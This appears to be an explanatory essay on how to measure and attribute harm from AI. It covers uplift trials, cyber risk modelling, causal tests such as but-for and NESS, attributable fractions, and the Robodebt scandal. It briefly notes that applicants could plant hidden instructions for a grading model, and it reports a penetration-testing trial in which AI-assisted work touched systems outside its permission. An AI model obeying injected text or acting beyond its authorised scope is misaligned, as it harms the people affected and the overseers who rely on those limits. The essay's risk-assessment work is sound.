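Suppose a laboratory project succeeds only if someone plans it and carries it out correctly. A novice has a 20% chance of making a good plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so her overall chance is 1%. If an AI system raises her chance of making a good plan to 60%, her overall chance triples to 3%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect about one success without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

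Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of making a good plan and an 80% chance of carrying it out, so she succeeds 40% of the time. If the same system raises her chance of making a good plan to 90%, she succeeds 72% of the time. A trial of novices would produce a null result, even though the system raised experts' chance of success by 32 percentage points.

Experts are also better able to notice bad advice. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and novices with AI requested the right ones about as often as novices without it.

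The direct evidence of how much AI helps experts comes from very small exercises. In one, described in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, six biologists were each paired with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease, so the model may have made up for missing expertise. But the graders had no plans from a comparison group working without AI, so their estimates of the time saved are guesses.

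In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model gave more useful help to users with more expertise, though one test compared seven chemists who had the model with only three who did not. In another trial, teams without the relevant expertise reported moderate to high uplift in planning a biological attack, but all of their plans turned out to have critical gaps. Asking people how much AI helped them is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they produced.

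Better trials with experts will be difficult to run. Novices are roughly interchangeable, but one expert may have spent three years in a laboratory and another twenty, so random assignment is unlikely to balance a group of ten. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that many such trials will be substantially harder to design, and recommends piloting them now.

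### Why results age

The laboratory trial used the best models of mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Newer models may be better at the tasks on which the old ones gave bad advice. People also get better at using AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a complete novice might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it. A developer can also change a model during a trial, so that people who start in different months use different systems under the same name.

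Researchers can run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on every new model. They can't do this with a trial, which needs new participants each time. But a high benchmark score may not mean that a model helps novices. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, the laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. The GovAI essay recommends new trials, ideally every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice.

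Null results go out of date faster than positive ones, because a more capable successor may help people even if a 2025 model gave them no measurable help. When a model already gives substantial help, its more capable successor will probably give at least as much unless the developer adds safeguards. Even for the model tested, a null result applies only to the tasks in the trial, and an attacker could choose a different route.

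### The six steps of a risk model

A trial can't show how many criminals would attempt an attack once it became easier, or how much damage they would do. To estimate this, researchers build risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method in December 2025, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

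1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The cyber study has nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Build a model of each scenario. The expected harm in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary stage of the attack does, so the chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities.
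3. Estimate the baseline, in which attackers get no significant help from AI. The cyber study used historical data, much of it from the previous two or three years, and a security expert reviewed each model.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The study used scores on two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts to estimate each factor on the assumption that attackers have an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task. In a Delphi process, the experts first make their estimates separately, then discuss them and estimate again.
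6. Simulate the result. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

Step 5 is the weakest. Nine security experts took part, but they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five imaginary experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated far larger increases in risk than the model did, in some cases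 more than ten times larger.

When two experts disagree about whether AI makes ransomware "significantly" worse, it is hard to know what they disagree about, but if both have filled in the same model, a reader can see that one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects each attack to succeed more often.

### More attempts, more success, better targets

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. *Volume uplift* is an increase in the number of attempts, and *efficacy uplift* is an increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. They calculate each by dividing the figure with AI by the baseline figure. *Target uplift* is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims, and they have no simple formula for it.

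For example, if criminals make 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected annual harm is 100 × 0.02 × $1 million = $2 million. If AI raises this to 300 attempts and a 3% success rate, the expected harm is 300 × 0.03 × $1 million = $9 million. Changing one factor at a time shows where the added $7 million comes from.

| What AI changes | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm | Added harm |
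|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2% | $2m | $0 |
| Volume only | 300 | 2% | $6m | $4m |
| Efficacy only | 100 | 3% | $3m | $1m |
| Both | 300 | 3% | $9m | $7m |

Volume alone adds $4 million and efficacy alone adds $1 million. The remaining $2 million comes from the two together, because the 200 extra attempts also succeed more often. AI causes both changes and no institution has to be involved, so this $2 million is not a joint harm like the insurer's 1,500 refusals.

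An analyst can divide that $2 million in several ways. Splitting it equally between volume and efficacy would attribute $5 million of the increase, or 71%, to volume. Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which suit factors that multiply. Here volume uplift is 3 and efficacy uplift is 1.5, so expected harm rises by a factor of 4.5 and volume's share is log 3 ÷ log 4.5, or 73%. Either convention is acceptable as long as the analyst states it.

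Target uplift can be harder to see. Suppose the criminals use AI to attack bigger firms, which lose $2 million in each successful attack. These firms defend themselves better, so only 1% of the 300 attempts succeed. The expected harm is $6 million, three times the baseline, even though the success rate has halved. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made the criminals less effective.

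In the cyber study, the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Efficacy also rose in seven scenarios. Volume rose most for the fraudulent emails and for data theft by low-skilled criminals. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, so the estimates do not support the idea that AI only lets attackers carry out more of the same attacks.

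The evidence for target uplift was mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of criminals attacking small firms but made little difference to the number attacking large ones. In the scenarios about infrastructure such as power and water, more attackers moved towards large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew faster at small ones.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states, the expected harm fell. The imaginary experts said this was because current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but the method also contributed. The language model tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which left out some of the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average.

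Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because the best AI system they considered could solve only 55% of the Cybench tasks. Even an accurate estimate would be of limited use to a company that hadn't decided how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all scored below 25%.

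### Why a rise in volume does not prove amplification

Suppose instead that AI triples the number of attempts to 300 but leaves the success rate at 2% and the damage at $1 million. A reasonable starting hypothesis is that AI is amplifying an existing harm, since the criminals could have achieved the same result by hiring more people. But the average can hide a change in how the attacks work.

For instance, 250 of the 300 attempts might be conventional fraudulent emails, which now succeed only 1% of the time because people have become warier. In the other 50, an AI agent tries a route that no person or older tool could have used, and succeeds 7% of the time. That makes 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 expected successes in 300 attempts, which is still 2%. In a risk model, this would appear as a volume uplift of 3 and no efficacy uplift, although more than half of the harm now comes by the new route.

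A higher success rate does not prove that a harm is new, either. Scam emails written with AI may fool more people, but the criminals could have hired a better writer. In both cases, an investigator has to trace how a sample of successful attempts worked.

### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

Trials and risk models both need an outcome that somebody can check. An evaluator can check whether a firewall kept an intruder out, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a grant application deserved a 3 or a 4. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such cases, noting that the right answer may be unknowable, emerge only years later, or cost too much to establish. An organisation may also prefer not to collect it, for example because staff don't want anyone to measure their accuracy.

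MARIA therefore compares a new AI system with the process it would replace, without asking which of them is right. It calculates the marginal risk separately for matters such as reliability, fairness, security and cost. Evaluators can use three kinds of measure:

- *Predictability* is how far a system gives the same answer when evaluators repeat a case, reword it or put its parts in a different order.
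- *Capability* includes benchmark scores, speed, and how often the system agrees with human reviewers.
- *Interaction dominance* is how well each system does against the other in a game with simple rules, such as trying to change the other's mind.

One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither ranks above the other, the evaluators report that they cannot rank the two.

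Chen and colleagues tried the first stages of their method at an organisation where two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wanted to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. The model scored repeated cases consistently, but its scores were slightly more sensitive to rewording than the human scores. The model agreed with human reviewers less often than they agreed with each other. It also seemed to favour large vendors slightly, and it worked faster than the human reviewers. It created a security problem because applicants could hide instructions to it in their applications. The researchers give no figures for these differences, so the case illustrates the method without measuring how much risk the model added.

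MARIA would be good at finding the layout fault at the invented insurer. An evaluator who rearranged the forms from the affected hospital group would see refusals turn into approvals, without needing to know which patients deserved treatment. Repeating each case would not reveal the fault, because the model makes the same mistake every time. MARIA would also miss the 4,000 patients whom the clerks and the model both refuse, since it treats agreement with the old process as a good sign.

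Chen and colleagues state that their case study assumes that the old process carries a tolerable level of risk, that the AI system has not learned to repeat the faults of past decisions, and that AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards. Because the comparison assumes this last point, an evaluator who wants to know whether AI creates such a risk has to investigate it separately.

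### What these methods miss

All these methods can miss how an institution responds when AI makes an action cheaper. A trial on the insurer's usual 100,000 requests would find 9,000 wrongful refusals by the model. But once each decision costs almost nothing, managers may require approval for many more treatments. If requests rise to 300,000 and the error rate stays at 9%, the model will wrongly refuse 27,000 requests a year. The trial would have missed 18,000 of these refusals because it held the number of requests fixed. Those 18,000 would not happen without both the cheap decisions and the managers' choice to require more approvals.

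Risk models include the attackers' response, since experts estimate how many more attempts AI would bring, but they don't account for the defenders' response in the same way. Murray and colleagues expect successful attacks to increase if defences don't improve, although a bank that loses money to fraud will usually try to improve its defences.

A gradual rollout offers one way to measure such responses. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested studying the period when a company has given a new tool to some users but not yet to others. If the insurer installed the model in a randomly chosen half of its regional offices, an investigator could compare requests, staff numbers and error rates between the two groups. She would still miss any policy change that head office imposed on every region.

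Volume and efficacy uplift are ratios, so neither can be calculated for a harm with no baseline cases, because that would mean dividing by zero. Suppose AI agents break into the wrong company's computers five times in a year, and older security scanners never did. An investigator can still report the five break-ins and the number of hours the agents worked, but she has no history from which to estimate next year's figure.

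How researchers choose what to study adds to the problem. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed those they considered unrealistic. This is sensible for estimating next year's losses, but it means their nine scenarios are mostly attacks that people already carry out. The general method is also meant to cover loss of control over AI systems, but so far its creators have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They do not claim it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption.

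Trials have a similar limitation, because researchers usually measure only the outcome they chose in advance. The penetration-testing trial revealed the overreach because the researchers had recorded everyone's screen and checked where the attacks went. If they had counted only successful findings, they would have reported that AI more than doubled people's performance and missed the 505 actions against systems that nobody had permission to touch.

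## Finding the causes of a harm that has already happened

Trials and risk models describe groups of people, so their averages can't establish why a particular patient was refused treatment. Philosophers and computer scientists call finding the cause of a particular event the problem of *actual causality*, and they distinguish it from establishing general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

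### The but-for test and backup causes

Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Open Casebook, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". Some databases of AI incidents use a similar test. The auditor at the invented insurer applied the but-for test each time she removed one condition and counted the refusals that disappeared.

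The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause, as with the two models that could each guide an attack on a water system. Suppose that a year after the audit, a patient from the affected hospital group sends in an incomplete file. Her refusal is overdetermined, because the company's rule and the layout fault would each be enough to cause it. Removing only one would not get her the treatment, so according to the test, neither caused the refusal.

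*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) describes two kinds of overdetermination. In the *duplicative* kind, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, so both are causes. In the *preemptive* kind, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, so only the early fire is a cause. The but-for test fails in both cases because it counts none of the fires as a cause.

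The patient's case could be of either kind, depending on how the software works. If the model adds up warning signs, and either the missing page or the odd layout alone would push her score past the limit, the causes are duplicative. If a checklist rejects incomplete files before the model processes them, the rule preempted the fault. The insurer should be able to tell from its logs which of these happened.

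The harm to explain is the wrongful refusal, regardless of when it happened and who or what issued it. Some lawyers try to save the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, for example as a "refusal by the model at 10.02 on Tuesday". That refusal could not have happened without the model, so the model passes the test. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer. By the same method, an injured man's hat becomes a cause of his injury if the description of the injury mentions the hat.

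### A necessary element of a sufficient set

In 1959 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a less demanding test. A factor is causally relevant if it belongs to a set of conditions "jointly sufficient for the production of the consequence" and the set would not be sufficient without it. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) developed this into the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

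To apply the test, an investigator lists the conditions that were present, picks a set of them that was enough to produce the harm, and removes the suspected cause from that set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the suspected cause was a real cause. For the patient in the duplicative case, one such set contains the incomplete file, the company's rule and the software that enforces it. Another contains the form's layout, the association the model had learned and the hurried review. The rule is necessary to the first set and the learned association to the second, so both caused the refusal. If the checklist rejected the file before the model read it, the second set was never complete and, like the fire that arrived after the house had burned down, did not cause the harm.

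The test also works when no single cause is necessary or sufficient. Suppose an employer runs three screening programs and rejects anyone whom at least two of them mark down. All three mark down the same applicant. She would still be rejected if any one program were removed, and no program could have rejected her alone. But any two are enough to reject her, and each program is necessary to the pairs that include it.

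It is harder to tell whether a model caused a refusal when a human reviewer read its recommendation, because the reviewer may have had other reasons to refuse. Wright argues that a piece of information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of that decision. On that view, a slanted summary can be a cause of a refusal even if the reviewer would have refused without it. That seems right as an account of how the decision was made, but it doesn't show that the patient would have done better with an accurate summary.

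Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Its weakness is that an investigator has to know what would have been sufficient for the harm, which requires general knowledge of how such events happen. This is easier to test with software than with fires, because the auditor can run the same file again with a different layout if the insurer has kept the version of the model it used.

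### Holding the facts fixed

Computer scientists have turned these ideas into equations. An investigator represents each relevant fact as a variable and writes an equation for how it depends on the others, then changes one variable and recalculates. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets three conditions for a cause:

1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
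2. Changing the suspected cause removes the harm. While making the change, the investigator may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had.
3. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous.

In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived without her throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw fails the test because Suzy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it.

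The preemptive version of the patient's case works the same way. Let C be 1 if the checklist refuses her file and M be 1 if the model does. The equations are:

- C = 1 if the rule exists and the file is incomplete.
- M = 1 if the model has the layout fault and C = 0.
- The patient loses her treatment if C = 1 or M = 1.

In fact, C was 1 and M was 0. Removing the rule changes C to 0, but then M becomes 1 and she still doesn't get the treatment, so the rule fails the but-for test. If the investigator holds M at its actual value of 0, removing the rule gets her the treatment, so the rule was a cause. In the duplicative version, the investigator has to change both the rule and the fault to save her. Under Halpern's definition, the pair is then the cause, and the rule and the fault are each part of it.

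The legal and mathematical approaches have partly converged. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) considers twelve definitions based on sufficient sets, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. Researchers have proposed several refinements to Halpern's definition, but *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on it.

Any verdict reached this way depends on how the investigator models the system. Halpern and Pearl stress in *Causes and Explanations* that every causal claim is relative to a particular model of the world. If the insurer's expert leaves the checklist out of his equations and the patient's expert includes it, they will disagree about the cause, and they would do better to argue about whether the checklist existed.

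### When the totals hide the harm

Two actions can have the same average result and still harm different numbers of people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of an imaginary disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it. The survival rate is the same, but the second drug harms 10% of the patients who take it, while the first harms nobody.

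Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. For one person, with U for how well off she is:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U under the default − U in fact)

Taking the maximum stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Benefit is defined as the reverse of harm, and benefit minus harm gives the change in the average. That change is 30% for both drugs, because the first has a benefit of 30% and no harm, while the second has a benefit of 40% and a harm of 10%.

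Marginal risk is a difference between averages, so it can hide a change in who is harmed. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses 4,000 patients, as many as the clerks did before it, so its marginal risk is zero. If they are 4,000 different patients, the model has harmed 4,000 people and spared 4,000 others, but an auditor would discover this only by comparing files one by one.

The main philosophical objection to counterfactual definitions of harm is that they fail when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack, but a cannonball would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so a simple counterfactual definition implies that the heart attack did not harm him. An insurer could similarly argue that its model harmed none of the patients whom clerks would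 also have refused. To avoid this, the paper bases its definition of harm on a fuller definition of causation, with separate variables for death by heart attack and death by cannonball. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by following one causal path and blocking the backup.

The choice of default is harder to settle with mathematics. In an appendix to the longer version of *Counterfactual harm*, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, and whether she has harmed him depends on whether she was obliged to. At the insurer, the model harmed the extra patients if the default is what the clerks used to do, but all 9,000 patients suffered harm if the default is what the contracts promised. Choosing between them is a moral and legal judgment, so the investigator should say which default she used.

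### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Consider an invented agency that pays benefits. Under a careful policy, officials contact a claimant before they stop a payment because of mismatched records. Under a harsh policy, they stop the payment at once. Officials can look for mismatches by hand or use an AI system, which finds many more, including many false ones. The agency's wrongful decisions per 10,000 cases would be:

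| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 10 | 15 |
| Harsh policy | 50 | 400 |

With both the harsh policy and the AI system, the agency makes 400 wrongful decisions. Removing the AI system would prevent 350 of them (87.5%), and restoring the careful policy would prevent 385 (96.25%). The two shares add up to 183.75% because most of the decisions count towards both, as with the insurer's refusals. A false match does little damage if an official telephones the claimant first, and a harsh policy does less damage if officials find few mismatches.

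Ten of the 400 would happen with neither the AI system nor the harsh policy. The AI system alone adds 5 and the harsh policy alone adds 40. The remaining 345 are the joint part:

400 − 50 − 15 + 10 = 345

This calculation assumes that neither factor ever prevents a mistake. It also counts any decision that either factor alone would have produced twice, once in the 5 and once in the 40. At most 5 decisions can be counted twice, so between 345 and 350 decisions needed both factors.

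"What percentage was due to AI?" therefore has several defensible answers.

| Way of counting | Decisions | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI adds under the careful policy | 5 | 1.25% |
| The average of what AI adds under each policy | 177.5 | 44.4% |
| What removing AI would prevent now | 350 | 87.5% |
| Decisions that began with a match found by AI | 400 | 100% |

Someone choosing a remedy needs the 350 and the 385 rather than the 44.4%, because no available change to the agency would prevent 177.5 wrongful decisions. The 44.4% is a kind of average called the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide joint gains.

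Epidemiologists have dealt for decades with harms that have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a disease as the result of a *sufficient cause*, a complete set of component causes that together produce it. In the paper's invented figures for head and neck cancer, the yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and drinking for 67%. The sum of such shares has no upper limit, because each case can have many component causes.

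They also describe a mistake that is easy to repeat with AI. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the shares caused by smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left over. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it argued that AI could explain only 3.75% of the wrongful decisions because the harsh policy explained 96.25% of them.

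Which cause looks important can also depend on which cases an investigator compares. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will call the trait genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will blame the diet. Similarly, a researcher who compares harsh agencies with and without AI sees wrongful decisions rise from 50 to 400 with AI, and blames AI. Another who compares lenient and harsh agencies that all use AI sees them rise from 15 to 400 under the harsh policy, and blames the policy. People who see AI as an amplifier and people who see it as a new source of danger may disagree partly because they are making different comparisons.

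How strong a cause appears also depends on how common the conditions it interacts with are. If a tenth of agencies have the harsh policy, the AI system adds an average of 39.5 wrongful decisions per 10,000 cases. If half do, the same software adds 177.5. A vendor that tests its product only at agencies without the policy will find an increase of 5 per 10,000.

### What totals cannot show

The difference between 87.5% and 100% in the table is an old problem in compensation cases. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes *excess cases*, which would not have occurred within a given period without an exposure, from *etiologic cases*, in which the exposure played some causal role. In its example, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, and 18 would have done so anyway, so the excess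 is 6 cases, or 25% of the total. These totals would be the same whether the radiation brought every case forward by five years, and so played a part in all 24, or produced harmful mutations in only six soldiers, and so played a part in six.

A factor can contribute to far more harm than its removal would prevent. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows that backup causes can make a true cause look as if it had no effect. If officials working by hand would have stopped every payment that the AI system led them to stop, the agency's totals would be the same with and without AI. Only the individual files could show that a false match had triggered each decision.

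### Replacing one thing at a time

An investigator can work through the four-cell table by first replacing the AI system with officials who work under the same policy, which lowers the total from 400 wrongful decisions to 50. She then replaces it with simple software, because a comparison with humans can't separate the effect of AI from that of automation in general. Suppose an old data-matching program with fixed rules would have produced 300 wrongful decisions under the harsh policy. Older tools could then have produced 250 of the 350 extra wrongful decisions, so those 250 are an amplified institutional harm. An explanation of the other 100 has to include what the AI system does differently.

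Next she keeps the AI system and changes the policy. The total falls from 400 to 15, so the system does little damage when officials check its results. If the total had stayed near 400, she would look for a fault in the system that officials could not catch.

She also has to ask what the agency would have done without AI. It might have hired a contractor whose staff would have made 200 wrongful decisions per 10,000 cases, in which case the AI system added 200 instead of 350. Or the agency might have adopted the harsh policy only because AI made it cheap to enforce. Without AI it would have kept the careful policy and made 10 wrongful decisions, so the decision to bring in AI accounts for 390. Budget papers, minutes and tender documents are the best evidence, especially if they were written before the harm became public. Managers' later accounts are less reliable, since by then they know which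 answer helps them.

### Filling the cells

Each cell needs its own evidence.

| Cell | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh policy with AI | A random sample of recent files, which experienced officials decide again without seeing the outcome | Successful appeals leave out everyone who never appealed |
| Harsh policy without AI | Offices still waiting for the system during a staged rollout, or manual decisions from after the policy change | Managers may have chosen the easiest offices to go first |
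| Careful policy with AI | Other offices that use the same system under a gentler policy, or old files run through it again | A rerun shows what the system flags, but officials might have overruled it |
| Careful policy without AI | Manual records from before both changes | Old records omit mistakes that nobody noticed |

Finding rare mistakes requires large samples. A random sample of 1,000 files would contain about 40 wrongful decisions under the harsh policy with AI, but about one under the careful policy without it.

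Often one cell stays empty because the harsh policy and the AI system arrived on the same day, so nobody knows how many wrongful decisions the policy would have caused without AI. The investigator can still report that restoring the careful policy would prevent 385 wrongful decisions, but she can't say how many removing AI would prevent. A common error is to use the old manual figure of 10 for the missing number. That attributes 390 wrongful decisions to AI, including the 40 that the harsh policy alone would have caused.

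If the missing figure is the one for the careful policy with AI, she can work out how high it would have to be to change her conclusion. If that figure is *x*, the joint part is 400 − 50 − *x* + 10, or 360 − *x*. This falls below half of the 400 only if *x* exceeds 160, which would mean that AI multiplies wrongful decisions more than sixteenfold even when officials check every match. If nothing about the system suggests such a large increase, she can reasonably conclude that most of the harm was joint, as long as she says that she estimated one of the four figures.

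An empty cell is a reason to report a range instead of treating the missing effect as zero. Otherwise an organisation could clear itself by keeping poor records. Wright and Puppe note that some courts presume causation, or make defendants pay in proportion to its probability, when causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove.

### Cause and blame

Finding the causes of a harm does not settle who should be held responsible for it. Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long used the word "cause" for both questions, and they welcome the Restatement's newer terms, "factual causation" and "scope of liability".

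The distinction matters when another cause would have been enough to produce the same harm. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard, American courts have for generations allowed a wrongdoer to be held liable for supplying only one of several sufficient causes. Section 27 of the Restatement now treats each such act as a factual cause, but Sebok explains in *Damages* that a separate provision covers payment. If two wrongful causes act at the same moment, both parties are liable for all or part of the damage. If a wrongful cause comes before an innocent one that would have done the same harm, the wrongdoer does not pay for what would have happened anyway. An insurer that wrongly refused a treatment a month before the patient's cover lawfully ended might therefore owe her for only that month.

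Outside the courts, blame often goes to whoever was closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Early on, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The investigators also noted that the driver had failed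 to brake.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are never at fault. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers concentrated on human error, but the control room also had no direct gauge for the level of the cooling water, and managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks.

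In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed a computer fault rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had traced the error to the software. That is a good reason to distrust explanations from the first few days after an accident, whether they blame a person or a program.

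To check whether a reviewer at the insurer deserves the blame for signing a wrongful refusal, an investigator can vary the reviewer instead of the model. She gives other competent reviewers the same file and summary, and the same one minute to review them. If they miss the mistake too, dismissing him would not prevent similar mistakes, and she should ask who set the time limit. If most of them catch it, his own conduct made a difference.

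## Applying the causal tests to automated benefit decisions

Two real scandals, both examined by official inquiries, resemble the example of the invented benefits agency. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for benefit debts it had no legal basis to claim, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Both governments relied partly on software, but only the Dutch software was trained on data.

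### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

In Australia, the benefit a person can receive for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared the earnings people declared with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later reported that officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year (overview reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). They contacted each person and, if that didn't explain the difference between the two figures, asked her employers for details of her pay.

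Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking the employers. If the person didn't explain the difference, software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. The department then treated the average as the person's actual income.

Suppose a student with no job receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from July, when the tax year starts, until December. In January she leaves the benefit and starts work at $2,000 a fortnight, so by the end of June she has earned $26,000. Under simplified rules, a person on the benefit can earn $200 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. The student owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was on the benefit. But averaging her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut her benefit by $400 a fortnight. Over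 the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, this produces a debt of $5,200, and a 10% penalty brings it to $5,720.

Now suppose a man earned $1,000 in every fortnight of that year and declared none of it during the 13 fortnights he spent on the benefit. He really would owe $5,200. Both people earned the same total over the year, so even a perfect computer couldn't tell them apart without their payslips. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission.

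The department also made people responsible for disproving the debt. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It sent some letters to addresses that people had left years before. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Some people who responded confirmed the annual total because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the department would average it.

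In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Robodebt did not involve machine learning. The Royal Commission described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could take only predefined actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt can therefore show how a bad policy and ordinary automation combine, but it provides no evidence about what AI adds.

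### Warnings about the law

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing that proposal. It found that in 2017 a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It concluded that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly.

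The Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers used the report to defend the scheme. Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging for everyone else. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General also advised that averages could not prove a debt.

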